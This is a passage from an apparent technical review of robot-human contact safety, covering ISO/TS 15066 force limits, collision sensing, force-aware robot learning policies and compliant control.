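Here u is the direction of impact, M describes the arm's inertia as measured at its joints, and J converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. The denominator is the acceleration that a one-newton push would produce in that direction, so dividing one by it gives a mass.

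Zanella and colleagues compared the two methods for the Panda across its workspace. The shortcut usually overestimated the mass, so its average speed limits for short impacts were lower than those calculated from the reflected mass: 90% of the value for hands, 70% for the face and 57% for the chest. This is safe but reduces productivity. In postures where the shortcut underestimates the mass, it permits speeds that are too high. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, go further and call the shortcut incorrect.

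Underestimating the arm's effective mass matters more when the hand is trapped. Suppose the shortcut gives 4 kg but the effective mass is actually 8 kg. At the speed limits calculated above, the peak force on a free hand would be 290 N instead of 280 N, a negligible difference, because the reduced mass depends mostly on the hand's small mass. On a trapped hand, the peak force would be 198 N instead of 140 N.

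Calculating the reflected mass requires data that users may not have. In *ISO/TS 15066*, a paper on conflicting readings of the specification, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) worked with four commercial robots and found reliable manufacturer figures for the masses of only one. For another, they had to use the weight of the entire robot.

### Trapped hands

The same paper shows that ISO/TS 15066 is unclear about the most dangerous case. One passage defines a contact as transient if the body part can recoil and as quasi-static if it can't. A later passage also requires transient contact to be brief and quasi-static contact to be prolonged. Many robots now detect a collision and back away at once, so a hand might be trapped against a table for only a tenth of a second. This contact is brief but constrained, so it fits neither of the later definitions.

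According to a guide from TÜV Austria, a certification company, transient contact lasts at most half a second and the person can withdraw afterwards. By that definition, the brief clamp would count as transient, and the 4 kg robot could move at 1.4 m/s if the hand is given its usual mass of 0.6 kg. Treating the hand as immovable lowers the permitted speed to 0.51 m/s under the short-impact force limit and 0.26 m/s under the sustained limit. Zanella and colleagues recommend using the sustained limit with an immovable hand wherever clamping is possible, and they find that the specification's own method may underestimate the risk there.

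### Sharp edges

Pain tests with blunt probes are of little use for judging the danger from a robot holding a screwdriver. ISO/TS 15066 covers only blunt contact. Its guidance is to avoid sharp contact in all cases, but some jobs require edged tools or parts.

For *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024), Thumm and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested edged and pointed objects on animal tissue. They struck 351 pig dew claws (the small toes at the back of the foot, which resemble human fingers) and 117 chicken drumsticks, all held in place. Impacts at 0.25 m/s and above easily cut the skin of the dew claws. The blunt-contact limit for a trapped hand and a 4 kg robot is 0.26 m/s, which is fast enough for an edge to break skin. They conclude that the specification's limits are too high to prevent skin damage from sharp objects in constrained contact. The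 criticism is fair if people apply the limits to sharp tools, though the specification doesn't claim to cover them.

The group then repeated the experiment with tissue that could move. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024), Kirschner, Yang and colleagues hung pig feet on one pendulum and swung a second, representing the robot, into them 720 times. The second pendulum had an effective mass of about 3 to 9 kg, moved at 0.25 to 2 m/s and carried a wedge, a pointed corner or a sheet 1.5 mm thick. The researchers checked the skin for imprints and cuts and, where they found clear damage, looked for injuries to tendon or bone.

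When the "human" pendulum was set to 2.6 kg, the lighter of its two settings, the pointed corner cut the skin in 54% of all impacts, 25% of those at speeds up to 1 m/s, and none of those up to 0.5 m/s. The wedge caused no cuts at speeds up to 1 m/s. At the heavier setting, 6.4 kg, the corner still cut the skin in 17% of the slowest impacts. Tendon or bone injuries occurred in 19 impacts, all above 1 m/s. No bone broke completely, as some had in the constrained tests.

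A body part is harder to injure when it is free to move, but the sources disagree about how much. Thumm and colleagues write that critical skin injuries occur at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the body part is free. The pig-foot study reports only that the masses and speeds that cause injury are "more than double" those in the constrained tests. Its pendulum went no faster than 2 m/s, so a factor of 20 would require trapped skin to split at 0.1 m/s or less. "More than double" is the safer figure to use in design.

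Neither figure applies directly to people. Pig skin is 1 to 6 mm thick, compared with about 2.3 mm on the back of a human hand, and dead tissue can't show whether an imprint would have become a bruise. The lighter pendulum also weighed more than four times the 0.6 kg that ISO/TS 15066 assigns to a hand, because it represented the hand and lower arm together. A hand that moved more freely might have been injured less.

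### Pain instead of injury

Researchers can't injure volunteers to find out how much force injures people, so the limits use the onset of pain instead. These limits are conservative if pain always begins before injury. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) states this as an assumption. Zanella and colleagues explain that this assumption is hard to check because existing injury data come mostly from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which reveal little about mild injuries in living people.

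The Magdeburg tests offer some evidence that, in blunt contact with healthy adults, loads up to the onset of pain appear to do little harm. The tests produced about 29,000 individual results, and supervisors checked for swelling or bleeding under the skin after each load test. The insurer did not have to settle any claims between 2015 and 2019.

Pain may not increase with danger at some points on the body, such as the neck. The physicians who advised the Magdeburg group ruled out all tests on the neck muscle, because pressure there could affect nerves that control vital functions and make a volunteer faint. So Behrens and Pliske had to estimate the neck muscle's limit by multiplying the jaw muscle's by 1.1.

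The studies also tested a narrow range of volunteers. The Mainz study tested healthy adults. The Magdeburg group excluded anyone above working age, and physicians turned away people whose health conditions might cause complications or distort the results. Park and colleagues tested 90 Korean men, and Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested 40 healthy men.

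This makes sense for factories, whose workers are mostly healthy adults. Robots in homes and hospitals will also touch children and frail older people. A child's hand is lighter than an adult's, which makes it easier to push away, but the child's tissue may tolerate less force. The formula would need a new mass, stiffness and force limit for each group, and there is no reason to expect the errors from using adult values to cancel out.

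### Checking the limits by measurement

Despite these weaknesses, the limits are practical because an installer can test a robot against them. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues did this with a commercial device that uses a spring and damper to imitate a part of the body. The robot runs into the device, which records the force over time and compares the peak with the short-impact limit and the force that remains afterward with the sustained limit. The installer doesn't need to know the robot's effective mass, because the measured force already includes its effect.

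Fixed limits also work without cameras or any model of the person. Zanella and colleagues point out that many small companies prefer such simple arrangements, in which the installer sets the robot's speed for the worst case. The robot works more slowly but stays within the limits whatever part of the body it hits. According to the specification, its values come from limited data and may change as better studies appear.

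A measurement's usefulness depends on the chosen scenario. The device applies its two limits by duration alone and can't detect whether a person could recoil. The result also holds only for the motions tested. This is a minor limitation for a robot that repeats one programmed path, but a learned policy may take a different path each time, which makes it harder to validate a whole application.

### What the force reading leaves out

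How much force is safe depends on the contact area, the body part, the person's age and whether there is a table behind their hand, and a sensor in the robot's wrist measures none of these.

The reading also comes too late in an impact. In the spring model, the force on a free hand hit by the 4 kg robot peaks about 4 milliseconds after first contact, but a policy that issues 15 commands a second has 67 milliseconds between commands. Thumm and colleagues note that even robots designed to stop when they detect contact react too slowly to reduce the first peak by much. Stopping mainly helps with the squeezing that follows.

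A robot would therefore need the missing facts before it touches anyone. A camera might show a hand, a face or a tabletop, and the robot's software may already record which tool is in the gripper. Zanella and colleagues estimate that a robot could move more than ten times faster and stay within the limits if it reliably recognised that it could only touch a less sensitive region, such as an arm or the torso, and that this region could not be trapped. Without that information, a Panda has to assume that it is about to hit a trapped face, which restricts it to about 0.10 m/s. The limits wouldn't justify even that speed if the gripper held a knife, because they cover only blunt contact.

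## Sensing contact and feeding it to the policy

A robot can react only to contacts its sensors detect. Many policies that take force as an input get it from a single sensor in the wrist, whose reading barely changes when the arm's elbow presses against someone. A contact at the gripper does change the reading, but the policy may respond too late or may have learned to ignore it.

### Which contacts each sensor registers

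A wrist force-torque sensor sits between the arm and the gripper and measures the force and torque passing between them. Strain gauges inside it record how far a precisely machined metal part bends. *FACTR 2* (2026), which develops a substitute for these sensors on low-cost arms, notes that the sensor can cost more than the arm. *FAVLA* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives typical rates of 100 to 1,000 readings a second, compared with 15 images a second from a camera.

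The wrist sensor registers anything that pushes on the gripper, the tool or a held object, but almost nothing that touches only the arm behind it. It also misses most of the force on a finger pinched in the gripper, because the two jaws push equally hard in opposite directions and their forces cancel before they reach the wrist.

Torque sensors in the joints cover more of the arm. *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018) explains that a push on the elbow produces torque in the joints between the base and the elbow but not in the joints beyond it. Software can therefore work out which segment hit something by finding the joint farthest from the base that shows an unexplained torque.

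The sensitivity of these sensors depends on leverage. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, measured 2,250 collisions with three robots. One was a Kuka iiwa, which has a torque sensor in every joint and supplied data 1,000 times a second. In some tests they set it to stop at an external torque of 10 N·m. A push half a metre from a joint's axis reaches that limit at 20 N, but a push 10 cm from the axis needs 100 N. Contacts close to the base are hard to detect because a push there has little leverage about any joint.

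Fingertip tactile sensors record how an object presses on each point of the finger, while a wrist sensor gives only six numbers for the whole hand. Many use a tiny camera to film the inside of a soft pad, so the camera's frame rate limits how often they can report. They can detect a person's pinched finger if it lies against the pad, but not contact with the back of the robot's hand or its arm. According to *FACTR 2*, cheaper sensors use soft materials that aren't designed for the larger forces at the end of an arm.

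An artificial skin can cover the arm itself. Svarny and colleagues tested AIRSKIN, an industrial product made of soft pads that trigger a stop when something presses on them. The robot receives a stop signal instead of a force in newtons, and how fast it responds depends mainly on how it brakes. Parts the pads don't cover, often the tool and the object in the gripper, are unprotected. One of the robots they tested, a 255 kg industrial arm, couldn't have worked beside people without the skin because it wouldn't have stopped after hitting someone.

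The pads also absorb energy. In the spring model of a collision, a hand compressed with 140 N stores 140² / (2 × 75,000) = 0.13 joules. A pad with a stiffness of 3,000 N/m that can compress by 16 mm stores up to ½ × 3,000 × 0.016² = 0.38 joules. Svarny and colleagues add the pad's energy to the energy balance in ISO/TS 15066. For a UR10e, a common collaborative arm, this doubles the permitted speed against a trapped hand from 0.13 to 0.26 m/s. They measured a reduction of about 40% in the force of short impacts with padding. In clamping tests, they couldn't separate the skin's effect from that of the collaborative robots' own collision detection. Two of the researchers work for the skin's manufacturer, but the team has published its data.

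### Detecting a collision from unexplained torque

An arm with no skin and no torque sensors can still detect a collision from the current in its motors. Software converts the current into torque and subtracts the torque that the motion should have required:

external torque = measured torque − expected torque

The expected torque is the torque needed to accelerate the arm, hold it up against gravity and overcome friction. If the expected torque at a joint is 20 N·m and the motor supplies 26 N·m, something is pushing back with 6 N·m, which corresponds to a force of 12 N at half a metre from the axis.

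Software has to derive acceleration from joint angles, which amplifies the noise, so many systems track the arm's momentum instead. A change in momentum that the motors, gravity and friction don't account for indicates an outside force.

The expected torque is never exact, so small differences appear even when the robot touches nothing. Engineers set a threshold above which a difference counts as a collision. *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots by Kinetostatic Analysis, Impedance Control* (2023) uses thresholds of 12 N and 1 N·m, chosen by trial, for a parallel robot, in which several legs carry one platform. Lower thresholds would catch gentler contacts but would stop the robot more often when nothing has touched it.

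*FACTR 2* replaces the calculated torque with a learned one.

1. The robot moves for about ten minutes without touching anything. Software records the joint angles and velocities, the gap between each joint's commanded and actual position, and the motor torque.
2. In about a minute, a small neural network learns to predict the torque from the recent motion. It needs a short history because friction and play in the gears depend on how a joint reached its current position.
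3. In use, the software subtracts this prediction from the measured torque 100 times a second. The remainder is the estimated external torque.

The researchers tested the method on a Franka, a $30,000 arm whose built-in torque sensors provided a reference. While a person pushed on the arm, the estimate differed from the reference by an average of 0.55 N·m per joint, compared with 1.47 N·m for a conventional observer. When the arm moved freely, the estimate strayed from zero by 0.41 N·m, slightly less than the Franka's own sensors did. An error of 0.55 N·m corresponds to a force error of about 1 N half a metre from a joint and 11 N at 5 cm.

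The method also runs on a $2,500 Piper arm. The Piper has no torque sensors to check the estimate against during contact, so the researchers asked people to operate the arm with force feedback and rate how easy it was. Different arms may need separate training, and the scale of the estimate depends on a motor constant that the manufacturer may state inaccurately. The network learns from an arm that carries nothing, so its estimate would count the weight of a full bottle in the gripper as an outside force.

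### Why the reaction misses the first peak

In the parallel-robot tests, the robot ran into a soft traffic cone, and the software detected each contact 9 to 58 milliseconds after it began. A robot travelling at 0.9 m/s, the highest speed reported for these collisions, covers 8 mm in 9 milliseconds and 5 cm in 58. *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015) reports a detection time of 105 milliseconds for a heavy wheeled robot that hit a dummy at 0.22 m/s.

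In the spring model, the force from a 4 kg arm peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact with a free hand and 11 milliseconds after contact with a trapped one. *SafePR* (2025), which tested contact detection on another parallel robot, found that the software detected harder contacts sooner because their force rises faster. But a stiffer contact also reaches its peak sooner, so earlier detection doesn't necessarily leave more time to react.

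The robot then has to stop. One of the UR10e's safety presets allows it 0.3 seconds, and the least restrictive allows one second. Both are far longer than the force takes to peak.

*SafePR* suggests that a robot could move much faster if it let go quickly enough for clamping to count as transient contact. The paper estimates a speed of 1.8 to 2.6 m/s within the 280 N limit for a hand. But the estimate comes from collisions with a traffic cone, and the paper acknowledges that a cone's mass and stiffness differ from a hand's. In the spring model, a 4 kg arm moving at 1.8 m/s hits a trapped hand with a peak force of nearly 1,000 N. The arm's effective mass would have to be about 0.3 kg to keep the peak below 280 N at that speed, however quickly the robot let go afterward.

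### Why force is hard for a VLA to use

A learned policy usually reacts more slowly than a collision detector. In the experiments in *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, the wrist sensor delivered 400 readings a second and the cameras delivered 15 images. The policy acted at the cameras' rate, so about 27 force readings arrived for every action. ForceVLA, one of the models compared, used only one of them. The readings it used were therefore about 67 milliseconds apart and can easily miss a short impact that the sensor can capture by taking a reading every 2.5 milliseconds.

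Some policies go much longer without new information. *ForceLDM* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy that outputs 32 actions and carries them all out before it processes another force reading. If the policy runs at the same rate as its demonstrations, 30 steps a second, the 32 actions take about a second.

Force readings are close to zero whenever the robot touches nothing, so for much of each demonstration the network receives sensor noise irrelevant to its next action.

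Policies also tend to neglect force data in favor of images. A VLA processes its input in units called tokens, and far more of them come from images than from the force sensor. Images alone often predict the demonstrator's next action well enough that training does little to make the network use other inputs.

The evidence is mixed on whether simply adding force readings to the policy's input helps. In the ForceVLA2 experiments, appending them to π0's input made no difference. When Tang and colleagues did much the same on five other tasks, π0's average success rate rose from 41% to 58.5%. The benefit seems to depend on the tasks and on details of the training.

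A policy can make almost no use of a good force sensor even if adding the force data raised its success rate, since extra inputs can change training in other ways. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* tested whether policies use force data by retraining them with random noise in place of the readings. TA-VLA, which condenses two seconds of force readings into one token, showed no statistically significant loss on any of the three tasks tested. ForceVLA's success at inserting a key fell from 42.5% to 15%, but it did no worse at pushing a button or inserting a plug.

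### FACT, step by step

The same paper proposes a method called FACT, which modifies π0.5 in four ways.

1. **Small corrections.** When flow matching blends demonstrated actions with noise, FACT uses blends with less than 20% noise about six times as often as the standard schedule. During contact, a useful correction can be smaller than a millimetre, and the extra low-noise examples train the network to reproduce such small movements.
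2. **Current force.** The software averages the latest 27 readings into one wrench. A small network turns this wrench into scaling factors for every layer of the part of the model that generates actions. Force can then change how the whole action network responds, instead of competing with the images as one more token.
3. **Recent force.** Another small network encodes the previous two seconds of readings as 30 tokens, which the action network receives with its other input.
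4. **No training on silence.** When the measured force is below 0.5 N, training leaves the force-processing parts unchanged, so they don't adapt to noise.

The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations of each of five tasks, with force feedback for the operator. They designed some tasks so that images wouldn't be enough. The keys looked identical but had different lengths, and the button locked only at a certain force. They then ran 40 trials per method and task, for a total of nearly 2,500 including additional tests. A trial succeeded if the robot finished the task within 60 seconds.

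| Task | π0.5 | π0.5 with FACT's noise schedule | FACT | ForceVLA | TA-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a power plug | 30% | 50% | 57.5% | 32.5% | 30% |
| Insert a USB plug | 37.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Push a button until it locks | 12.5% | 57.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Erase a board | 100% | 87.5% | 90% | 77.5% | 97.5% |
| Insert a key | 15% | 37.5% | 60% | 42.5% | 15% |
| Average | 39% | 56% | 66% | 40.5% | 37.5% |

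More than half of FACT's improvement came from the noise schedule, which uses no force data. The schedule raised the average by 17 points, and the force input added 10 more, mostly on the button and key tasks. The force input had no statistically significant benefit on the two plug tasks.

On board erasing, FACT did slightly worse than the plain model, failing 4 of 40 trials, but the difference could be due to chance. The few failures on this task happened because the eraser covered only part of the mark, not because it lost contact with the board.

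Replacing FACT's force readings with noise cut its success rate from 60% to 5% on the key task and from 75% to 17.5% on the button task, so FACT clearly uses force on both.

### What excess force looks like

The force data differ between success and failure. When the robot inserts a plug correctly, the force is zero during the approach and rises while the plug touches the socket and the robot searches for the right position. It drops to almost zero as the pins slide in, then rises sharply when the plug is fully seated.

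In one failed attempt, the plug was slightly misaligned and pressed against the rim of the socket. The force rose and levelled off at a high value without the earlier drop. Another policy kept pushing a key after it was seated.

The levelling off is consistent with the controller's design. At each policy step, the controller calculates a new target from the gripper's actual position, so position error doesn't accumulate when the arm is blocked. If the policy keeps commanding the same small step into the socket, the arm keeps pressing with about the same force. This limits the damage from a stuck plug, but it doesn't make the policy stop pushing.

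A seated plug and a jammed one can both produce a high reading, but only the seated one shows a drop before the final rise. Without the two-second history, FACT's success rate fell to 12.5% with the button and 20% with the key. A collision detector that compares only the current reading with a threshold has the same problem, because a force needed at the end of an insertion may be excessive at the start.

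### Deciding when force should matter

FAVLA runs its two parts at different rates to handle the difference in speed between cameras and force sensors. The vision-language model runs once per action chunk and predicts how much the force will vary during that chunk. The smaller action network then runs once if the force is predicted to stay steady and several times if it is predicted to vary, using the latest force readings each time. A learned gate in each layer controls how strongly these readings affect the action.

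Across five tasks of 20 to 30 trials each, FAVLA succeeded 88.8% of the time on average, compared with 69.6% for ForceVLA and 43.1% for π0. Li, Tang and colleagues also measured peak force on two tasks, one with gears and one with cardboard boxes, which they chose because both break easily.

| Policy | Average peak force, gear assembly (N) | Average peak force, box flipping (N) |
|---|---|---|
| π0 (no force input) | 12.5 | 12.8 |
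| TA-VLA | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| ForceVLA | 10.9 | 12.6 |
| FAVLA | 7.6 | 10.9 |

Force input didn't always make a policy gentler. TA-VLA pressed harder than π0 on the gears. When FAVLA had to flip a more slippery object, its peak force was 15.2 N, compared with 14.6 N for TA-VLA.

Faster reactions also explain only part of FAVLA's lower force. In the gear task, running the action network more often reduced the peak force from 13.6 to 12.0 N, and adding the gate reduced it further to 7.6 N. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute the second reduction to better aim, because the loose gear hit the base less often.

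*FACTR 2* also found that the moments before contact matter most. It used estimated torque to find the contacts in its demonstrations, then weighted selected parts of the demonstrations more heavily in training. Average task progress was 82% when training emphasised the last second before each contact and 67% when it emphasised only the contacts. Force data may therefore help most by teaching a policy where to aim, which reacting after contact cannot replace.

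*FR-VLA* (2026) describes a model that uses the images and the instruction to estimate whether the robot is moving freely or in a contact phase. This estimate adjusts the weight of the force readings in the action network, and the adjustment is smaller when the estimate is uncertain. The training labels come from the force data and mark the start of a contact when the force differs from its recent baseline by at least 5 N for 0.3 seconds.

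FR-VLA succeeded 58.3% of the time across six task stages with 20 trials each, compared with 35% without the adjustable weighting. On gear assembly, a simpler version that automatically gave more weight to larger forces succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 90% for FR-VLA. A falling force can be as informative as a high one, since it may show that a jammed part has come free.

This weighting could be dangerous around people. FR-VLA can reduce the influence of force when the images suggest free motion, which is when an unexpected bump would matter most. It also learned to give force less weight during steady contact while wiping a curved surface. This makes sense because a constant force carries little new information during wiping, but a hand trapped under the pad could also produce a constant force. The researchers tested neither situation, though they found that most phase-recognition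 errors occurred near the start and end of contact.

### Does force sensing make a robot safe?

Force sensing can make contact gentler. FAVLA's peak force on the gears was 39% lower than π0's. In a *FACTR 2* study with 20 participants, people steering a robot through a wiping task also exerted less force when they could feel the estimated contact force.

But these studies mostly measured whether the robot finished its task. FACT counted a trial as successful if it ended in time, and FR-VLA counted one as successful if the robot reached the goal without human help. Neither study scored damage. *FACTR 2* scored task progress, and Tang and colleagues reported success rates. Li, Tang and colleagues came closest to measuring harm, but they recorded peak forces, not how many gears or boxes broke.

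Success rates don't reliably indicate how much damage a robot does. A plug that stops a few millimetres short counts as a failure, even if it pressed more gently than one that went in and scratched the socket. FACT's success rate is 27 points higher than π0.5's, so it completes more tasks. It may also cause less damage, since fewer plugs end up jammed against the rim, but the experiments don't establish this.

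The policies handled plugs, gears, boxes and similar objects, so the results are also not evidence about contact with people. Most had a force sensor only at the wrist and would have had almost no information about a person touching the robot's elbow.

Force sensors improve safety more reliably when a fixed rule uses their readings. A rule that stops the robot whenever unexplained torque exceeds a limit still applies if the policy has learned to ignore force. It can't prevent the first peak in force, and it works only for contacts that the sensors register, but it can end a squeeze that the policy would have continued.

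## Compliant control

A stop rule acts only after a sensor detects contact. A compliant robot yields when pushed, so the same position error produces less force than it would in a stiff robot. Engineers can build compliance into the hardware or produce it in software, and neither method requires the robot to identify what it is touching.

### Padding, soft fingers and springs

Passive compliance comes from materials and mechanisms that deform under load. It works without power, sensors or software, and it acts without delay. The simplest form is padding, such as the soft skin that Svarny and colleagues tested. In some of their setups, a robot could move at up to four times the speed prescribed by ISO/TS 15066 without exceeding the force limits, though this also depended on how the robot stopped and on the direction of impact.

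Soft fingers reduce the force on an object because springs in series are less stiff together than any one of them alone. Suppose a gripper with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m closes 2 mm too far on a rigid object. Bare metal fingers squeeze it with an extra 20 N. With rubber pads of 1,000 N/m, the combined stiffness falls to 1 / (1/10,000 + 1/1,000) = 909 N/m, and the extra force is 1.8 N. The pads also spread the load over a larger area, which lowers the pressure.

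A spring can also go inside a joint, between the motor and the link it moves. When the link hits something, the spring deflects before the force reaches the motor and its gears, so their inertia contributes less to the initial impact. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi describe designs that combine a rotary spring with a damper, and others whose stiffness can change. But the motor then moves the link through the spring, which makes accurate control harder.

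The remote centre compliance device keeps slightly misplaced pegs from jamming during assembly. When such a peg touches the rim of a hole, the rim pushes its tip sideways. If the peg can pivot only near the gripper, this push tilts it further out of line and it jams. The device sits between the wrist and gripper, and its flexible parts move the pivot point down to the mouth of the hole, so the same push corrects the peg's position. The device works well for pegs, but it is designed for one kind of insertion and can't adapt to other tasks, such as wiping a table.

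### Compliance in software

Impedance control makes the arm's tip behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target:

force = K × (target position − actual position) + D × (target velocity − actual velocity)

K is the stiffness and D is the damping, which keeps the arm from bouncing. The law resembles the PD loop in each joint, but the engineer sets the stiffness at the tip and can choose a different value for each direction. Software converts the force into joint torques, so the arm needs motors that can deliver a commanded torque. *Imp-ACT* sets the damping to 1.4 × √K, which is 44 newton-seconds per metre at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and 20 at 200 N/m.

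The motors limit how accurately the robot can imitate a spring. *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* tested this accuracy by applying constant forces in steps and measuring how far the robot moved at commanded stiffnesses from 100 to 2,000 N/m. That robot's motors drive it directly, without gears. In a geared arm, friction disturbs the relation between force and displacement more, and a light push may not move the arm at all.

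In admittance control, the robot measures the force on it and calculates how far to move in response. With a stiffness of 200 N/m, a measured push of 10 N shifts the target position by 5 cm, and an ordinary position controller carries out the move. Stiff, geared arms without torque control can therefore become compliant, and so can walking robots. *Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter* (2026) applies the method to a robot guide dog. The method's weakness is that the robot responds only to forces its sensors measure. An arm with a force sensor only in its wrist yields to a push on the gripper but stays rigid if someone pushes its elbow.

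ForceVLA2 uses hybrid force-position control, which traditionally relies on a matrix of zeros and ones to control force in some directions and position in others. The engineer has to know where the contact surface is and which way it faces, although newer systems learn this. *Force-Modulated Dexterity* (2026) describes *Force Policy* as learning both the directions and the choice between force and motion from demonstrations. If the surface disappears, the arm keeps moving in the force-controlled direction until it meets something else, so the software also has to limit the arm's speed.

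### A whiteboard and a 3 cm obstacle

Suppose a robot wiping a whiteboard under impedance control needs to press with 10 N. A stiff arm, at 1,000 N/m, needs a target position 1 cm behind the surface, while a soft arm, at 200 N/m, needs one 5 cm behind it.

Someone has left a 3 cm thick object on the board. The eraser rides up onto it while the target stays behind the board. The position error grows by 3 cm for both arms:

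stiff arm: 1,000 × (0.01 + 0.03) = 40 N

soft arm: 200 × (0.05 + 0.03) = 16 N

The obstacle adds 30 N to the stiff arm's force and 6 N to the soft arm's. A hybrid controller would settle at 10 N again, because it moves the eraser until the measured force matches the target.

The soft arm is less accurate and can't push as hard:

| | Stiff arm (1,000 N/m) | Soft arm (200 N/m) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady force on the 3 cm obstacle | 40 N | 16 N |
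| Lag behind the target when friction drags with 5 N | 5 mm | 25 mm |
| Sag under a 2 kg load the software doesn't know about | 2 cm | 10 cm |
| Greatest steady force if software caps the error at 10 cm | 100 N | 20 N |

A lag of 25 mm is enough to make the arm miss the edge of a mark. The soft arm could not remove a stain that takes 30 N unless the software allowed a larger error.

A less obvious drawback of softness is that a soft arm stores more energy than a stiff one when pressing equally hard. A spring of stiffness K pressing with force F stores F²/(2K) of energy, so at 10 N the soft arm's virtual spring holds 0.25 joules and the stiff arm's holds 0.05. If the eraser slips off the edge of the board, the soft arm jumps 5 cm toward its target and the stiff arm 1 cm.

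Many of these drawbacks disappear if the robot's stiffness differs by direction. A robot could be soft toward the board, where an obstacle would raise the force, and stiff along it, where friction makes the eraser lag.

### Why softness doesn't prevent the first blow

The forces in the whiteboard example arise after the arm has settled. In a collision, the force peaks within milliseconds, and that peak depends mainly on speed and effective mass. In the spring model from ISO/TS 15066, a 4 kg arm that hits a trapped hand at 0.5 m/s produces

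0.5 × √(4 × 75,000) = 274 N

The 75,000 N/m is the stiffness of the hand. The controller's stiffness doesn't appear in the formula because the hand stops the arm within about 4 mm and 11 milliseconds, before the controller's much softer virtual spring can build up much force. If the target keeps moving at 0.5 m/s and the damping follows the *Imp-ACT* rule, the controller adds about 5 N to the peak force at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and about 2 N at 200 N/m, while halving the speed would reduce the peak by 137 N.

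Measurements on a parallel robot fit this account. In *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), the robot's platform hit an obstacle at about 0.4 m/s and backed away under impedance control. The force curves for different stiffness settings separated only when the robot began to react, 15 to 18 milliseconds after contact. From then on, softer settings shortened the contact, which ended after 55 milliseconds with the softest setting and 100 milliseconds with the stiffest.

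Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose using impedance control to lower the arm's effective mass, which would raise the permitted speed. Software drives the motors so that the arm moves as if it were lighter. They tested this in simulation. On a real arm, the person would feel the arm's physical mass until the controller responded to the contact. The controller would have to respond before the force peaks, and a loop running 1,000 times a second would update about 4 to 11 times before then.

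### Passivity

A badly designed controller can feed energy into a contact, so that the arm chatters against a surface or swings back harder than someone pushed it. A passive controller can't do this, because it never gives back more energy than it has received and stored. Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control*, state the condition formally. A system is passive if it has a stored energy V, never negative, such that

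power flowing in ≥ rate at which V increases

Zanella and colleagues explain that passivity is useful because a passive robot remains stable in contact with any passive environment, even one that nobody has modelled. This suits a household robot, which will touch many things its designers never measured.

A virtual spring with constant stiffness is passive. It stores ½ × K × error² when something stretches it and returns the same amount on release. Changing the stiffness can break this balance:

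1. A person pushes a soft arm 5 cm away from its target. At 200 N/m, the virtual spring stores ½ × 200 × 0.05² = 0.25 joules, all of which came from the person.
2. The software raises the stiffness to 1,000 N/m. The stored energy jumps to 1.25 joules although the arm hasn't moved.
3. The person lets go. The arm springs back with five times the energy the person put in, and the motors supply the difference. Without damping, a 4 kg arm would reach 0.8 m/s.
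4. If the software lowers the stiffness again as the arm passes its target, the spring is slack and loses nothing. Repeating the cycle adds energy on every swing.

Damping removes energy, so a controller can stay passive if it stiffens slowly enough. For a single direction, the condition that Mühlbauer and colleagues derive reduces to

½ × rate of stiffness increase × error² ≤ D × velocity²

With an error of 5 cm, a damping of 20 and a speed of 0.1 m/s, the stiffness may rise by 160 N/m per second, so going from 200 to 1,000 N/m would take five seconds. If the arm is stationary against an obstacle, its speed is zero and the stiffness can't rise at all. This makes it harder for a robot to free a stuck drawer, but it is safer if the obstacle is a person. The other method leaves the requested stiffness unchanged and scales down the spring's stretch whenever the energy isn't available.

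Some controllers use an energy tank to store the energy that damping removes, then draw on it to increase stiffness later. *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization* (2026) describes a controller that needs no tank because it continually adjusts the arm's virtual inertia. Engineers can also check a stiffness schedule before the robot moves, using stability conditions reviewed in *Variable impedance control and learning* (2020). They must know the schedule in advance to do this, but a learned policy usually sets its stiffness during the task.

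Passivity does not guarantee safety. Zanella and colleagues warn that a passive robot with a lot of stored energy can still release it dangerously fast. Even a small amount of energy can hurt if it is concentrated on a small area. In their comparison, a needle can exert a pressure of more than 1,000 N per square centimetre, while a foam ball delivering the same energy exerts less than 50.

### Policies that choose their own stiffness

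Since no single stiffness suits a whole task, researchers now train policies to output a stiffness along with each target position. Training data is hard to find because a recorded path doesn't show how stiffly the robot should have followed it.

Reinforcement learning avoids the need for stiffness labels by trying different values, and *Impedance Cloning* credits early work of this kind with showing that a policy can learn to output stiffness. *Impedance Cloning* estimates the human operator's stiffness and trains the policy to copy it. *UniReflex* (2026) labels a direction as stiffer when the gap between the operator's commands and the robot's response is larger. *Stiffness Copilot* (2026), which assists a human operator, computes its labels in simulation, where the contact forces and the state of every object are known.

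Khalil, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *VIDP*, infer stiffness from position recordings alone. They collected more than 300 demonstrations for each of three tasks and measured how much the paths varied. The method makes the robot stiff where people all took nearly the same path, on the assumption that precision mattered there, and soft where the paths spread out. Stiffness increases linearly with 1/variance, from a minimum to a maximum. For example, if the range were 400 to 1,200 N/m and the paths spread by 2 mm at the tightest point and 10 mm at the loosest, a point with a spread of 4 mm would get about 575 N/m.

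Paths also vary because objects start in different places, which has nothing to do with compliance. The method therefore measures each path relative to landmarks such as the hole or a cable hook. Khalil and colleagues compared the result with two policies of fixed stiffness in 20 trials per task:

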